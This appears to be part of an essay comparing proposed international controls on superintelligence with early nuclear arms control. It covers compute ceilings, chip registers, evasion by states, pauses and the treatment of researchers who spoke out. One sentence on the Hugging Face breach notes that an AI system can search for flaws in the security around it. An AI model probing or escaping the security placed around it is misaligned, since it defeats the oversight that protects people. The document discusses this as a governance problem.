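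On 30 November Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026, which has the same title). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new level of capability, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

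OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's predictions are, on average, about as good as a guess among ten equally likely next pieces of text. A better model scores lower. But the score also depends on how the model divides text into pieces and which text the company uses for the test. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published scores come from tests on its private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

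Altman and Brockman did not specify a first limit, a timetable or a means of enforcement. Downes thinks this amounts to having no limits at all. That is a little harsh, since a company that publicly accepts the need for limits makes it easier for a government to set them. Amodei published proposals for legislation on the same day, so a government that wanted to act could draw on those as well as OpenAI's principles.

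### The older forms of control, applied to AI

| Older model | Current proposal | What inspectors would count or examine | What a cheat could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| International ownership | A joint laboratory, or an international monopoly on the largest computing centres | Computing centres, chips and staff | Copies of a trained model; methods that staff have learned |
| Inspection of national plants | Limits on the computing used to train a model | Chips, their buyers and the calculations in each training run | Unregistered chips; a large run split among several sites |
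| Prohibition of a weapon | A ban on superintelligence | Large training runs and the purpose of research | Better methods that need less computing |
| Restraint by researchers | Pauses and shared limits among companies | Training schedules and test scores | Work on a model that the company has not announced |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses work by Emery-Xu and colleagues, who have revived the 1946 idea of an international body that would own the dangerous work. For AI, this body might run the largest computing centres and do the most advanced research. No national laboratory could then lawfully train a model as large as the body's, so inspectors would not have to judge what a model was for.

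The consultants of 1946 expected that if a government seized a plant, the seizure would warn everyone else. AI would weaken this protection. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run it. A spy could copy the weights without disrupting the international laboratory, and inspectors would find nothing missing. The laboratory would need extremely good computer security as well as guards.

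**Inspection of computing centres.** *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to stop large training runs before they finish. Each run would be measured by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Proposals cited in the paper call for an initial ceiling of 10²⁵ operations per run and for monitoring any group of chips capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. A group running at exactly that speed would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours.

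A government that wanted to cheat could use fewer chips for longer. A group of chips a hundred times slower would need about 116 days. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the kind of arithmetic used for training, so the slower group would need 1,000 H100s in theory and perhaps 2,500 in practice. These would fit in part of an ordinary data centre, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards as well as visit the biggest sites.

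Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global register of chips, checks on buyers and controls on production. They also suggest building limits into the chips. A chip might stop working when its licence expired, or might connect only to a fixed group of others so that nobody could assemble a huge cluster. They concede that some of these hardware controls are not ready to use. Even if they were, the chips already in service would remain a problem, much as existing fissile material was in the 1950s.

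Better methods would also make a fixed ceiling out of date. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a developer could reach that level with one-eighth as much after three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the ceiling when tests show that smaller runs produce equally capable models. But each reduction would bring more computing centres under inspection, including many whose operators have no interest in advanced AI.

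**Prohibition.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an agreement that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people free to use current AI. In the September TIME article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning.

Nobody knows beforehand which training run might produce superintelligence, so inspectors cannot look for it as they look for a stock of nerve gas. A treaty would need to ban something inspectors could recognise, such as training runs above a certain size. A ban based on the purpose of research would face the same problem as the Biological Weapons Convention, under which governments disagree about which work is defensive. Nixon gave up biological weapons when his advisers saw little military use for them, but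 a president would find it much harder to give up a technology that advisers considered decisive.

**Voluntary pauses.** Only a few companies can train the most advanced models, and the July letter showed that many of their senior staff are concerned about the speed of development. In both respects the field resembles recombinant DNA research in 1974. But the companies have far more to lose by waiting than the biologists did. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, also pointed out that a coordinated slowdown raises antitrust problems, because the law may treat an agreement among competitors to hold back their products as collusion.

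Some companies have paused unilaterally. OpenAI says it stopped training its most capable models in September to review their safety and security, and on 30 November Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks. These pauses are better evidence of restraint than anything that followed the March 2023 letter, although they are short and the companies set the terms. Outsiders would also have trouble confirming them, because a busy computing centre could be serving customers or training a new model.

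### How far the nuclear analogy holds

In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe listed the differences between AI and early atomic energy, several of which have since changed.

**Private developers.** Zaidi and Dafoe pointed out that governments paid for and controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies were leading the development of AI. Companies still lead, but governments now decide more of what those companies may do. The United States, for example, blocked the sharing of models with Britain. Private ownership could make inspection easier within a country, because a government can fine a company or close its laboratory, whereas nobody had such authority over Stalin's bomb programme. The United States and China would still have to trust each other to enforce the rules at home.

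**Wide economic use.** This difference has grown. In 1946 the consultants were asking governments to give up control of an atomic power industry that did not yet exist, whereas a broad restriction on AI would interrupt work that businesses already depend on. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought AI had lower barriers to entry. The cost of the largest training runs has since raised the barrier to developing the most advanced models, but people can use and modify models that others have trained. Bengio warned in April 2026 that users can strip the safety controls from models they download (Fortune (2026)). A treaty could restrict only the largest training runs and leave most applications alone, but it would do little about models already on thousands of computers.

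AI has had no visible catastrophe comparable to Hiroshima, but the Hugging Face breach gave scientists and politicians a concrete failure to discuss, which they did not have in 2021. A closer precedent may be the Utah nerve gas accident of 1968, which killed only sheep but gave momentum to Meselson's campaign. The breach also supports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that accidents may be harder to manage with AI, because an AI system, unlike a stored atomic bomb, can search for flaws in the security around it.

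Verification remains harder for AI than for nuclear weapons, because satellite images may show a large computing centre but not what its chips are calculating. Researchers have done much more since 2021 to work out what inspectors could measure. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, compare advanced chips with fissile material, because developers need many of them and their supply chain is concentrated. They also note that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a model's weights has no direct nuclear equivalent. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that inspectors could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear treaties have handled, if governments developed the methods in time. That aim is reasonable for large new training runs, but not for copies of existing models.

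**Secrecy.** Zaidi and Dafoe described AI as more public than nuclear technology had been. The most advanced AI work has since become more secret. For example, one of the models in the Hugging Face breach was a research system that OpenAI had not released, so scientists outside the company could not have assessed its dangers beforehand. Open models, however, are spreading knowledge and capability in a way the Manhattan Project never allowed.

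**Military value.** Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more bombs add relatively little to its security, but Zaidi and Dafoe saw no obvious point at which further advances in AI would stop being useful. The lack of such a point remains one of the strongest reasons to doubt that rivals will accept a limit. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. They think an AI agreement would need a similar shared interest.

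Two differences on the list were more encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe thought the great powers of 2021 had less sharply opposed interests than the Americans and Soviets of 1946, and knew much more about each other. Scientists still benefit from this, as their joint statements show. But Trump's government knew a great deal about other countries' AI programmes at the time of his refusal at the United Nations, so better information has not removed the political obstacle.

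Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to suggest ways of governing AI. She found that most writers on an "IAEA for AI" stressed the idea's limits, including the IAEA's own trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of monitoring software and how fast AI changes. Many favoured several overlapping institutions over a copy of the nuclear agency. She still defends the comparison because people can use it to find useful ideas about deterrence, learn from past mistakes and discuss ambitious proposals more easily, even when the technologies differ.

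Her defence is convincing for ideas and ambitious proposals, but less so for warnings. If the 1946 plan failed because Stalin distrusted foreign surveyors, its failure is weak evidence against an agreement to count chips. If it failed because the Americans asked a rival to give up its programme while they kept their lead, the warning applies directly to an American plan for AI. Historians who use an earlier failure as a warning therefore have to show that its cause is still present. Hatz also selected works that drew lessons from nuclear history, so her review cannot show whether aviation or biology would offer better ones.

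The nuclear comparison may be more useful for regulation within a country. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and argued that AI laboratories should operate like nuclear plants. Some researchers in Hatz's review similarly want developers to prove that risks are below an agreed level before proceeding. OpenAI's November proposal follows the same principle. But a nuclear plant's operator must satisfy a regulator that can refuse a licence, and OpenAI did not say who would have that power over its models.

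### What happened to AI researchers who spoke out

AI companies have sometimes discouraged criticism by their staff. In December 2020 Google parted with Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares unless they signed a promise never to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on its governance team, had refused to sign even though the shares made up most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former employees from these terms.

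The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies not to punish staff who warned of serious risks. They wanted more than ordinary whistleblower protection, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, because many of the dangers they feared involved conduct that was not yet illegal.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 raises a question much like the one about Oppenheimer. OpenAI accused him of leaking information. He said that the document he had shared with outside researchers was harmless, and that the company had actually dismissed him out of anger over a memo in which he had warned the board about poor security. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal, and no public hearing tested either account.

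OpenAI also used subpoenas against some of its critics in 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena for private messages about a California AI safety bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the groups opposing its plans. Calvin was not an AI researcher, but the demand could have discouraged researchers from talking to groups like his. Joshua Achiam, then a senior OpenAI employee, criticised the subpoenas publicly and said he might be risking his career by doing so.

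Political attacks have mostly questioned the critics' motives. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would hurt its competitors. In 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of an existential threat, Jordan said that young employees who resign in public want to feel virtuous and already have their stock options. A company's warnings may well serve its interests, but at least one employee, Kokotajlo, was prepared to lose a great deal of money.

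Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has barred developers of the most advanced models from punishing staff responsible for managing catastrophic risks for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to suitable managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company. The law does not generally protect employees who go to a newspaper, and many staff have jobs it does not cover. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would cover AI workers more broadly.

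None of these cases closely resembles a revoked clearance, because the employers were private companies and the researchers could still publish, campaign or work elsewhere. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that Coxon and other former insiders testified about the dangers of AI before the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. They appeared as expert witnesses, unlike the scientists HUAC summoned to answer for their politics.

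A dismissal can still cut researchers off from evidence, as a revoked clearance does. Researchers who leave a laboratory lose access to its unreleased models and internal test results, so the company can answer their criticism by saying they have not seen the latest evidence. Aschenbrenner's case is the closest parallel, because his employer cited a breach of confidentiality and he said it was punishing him for a warning.

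The government action most like the Oppenheimer case was against a company. In early 2026 the US Defense Department moved to exclude Anthropic from military supply chains as a security risk, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the decision in court. In both cases officials used a security procedure during a dispute over policy. But Anthropic kept its laboratory and commercial customers, and it signed the White House accord that September.
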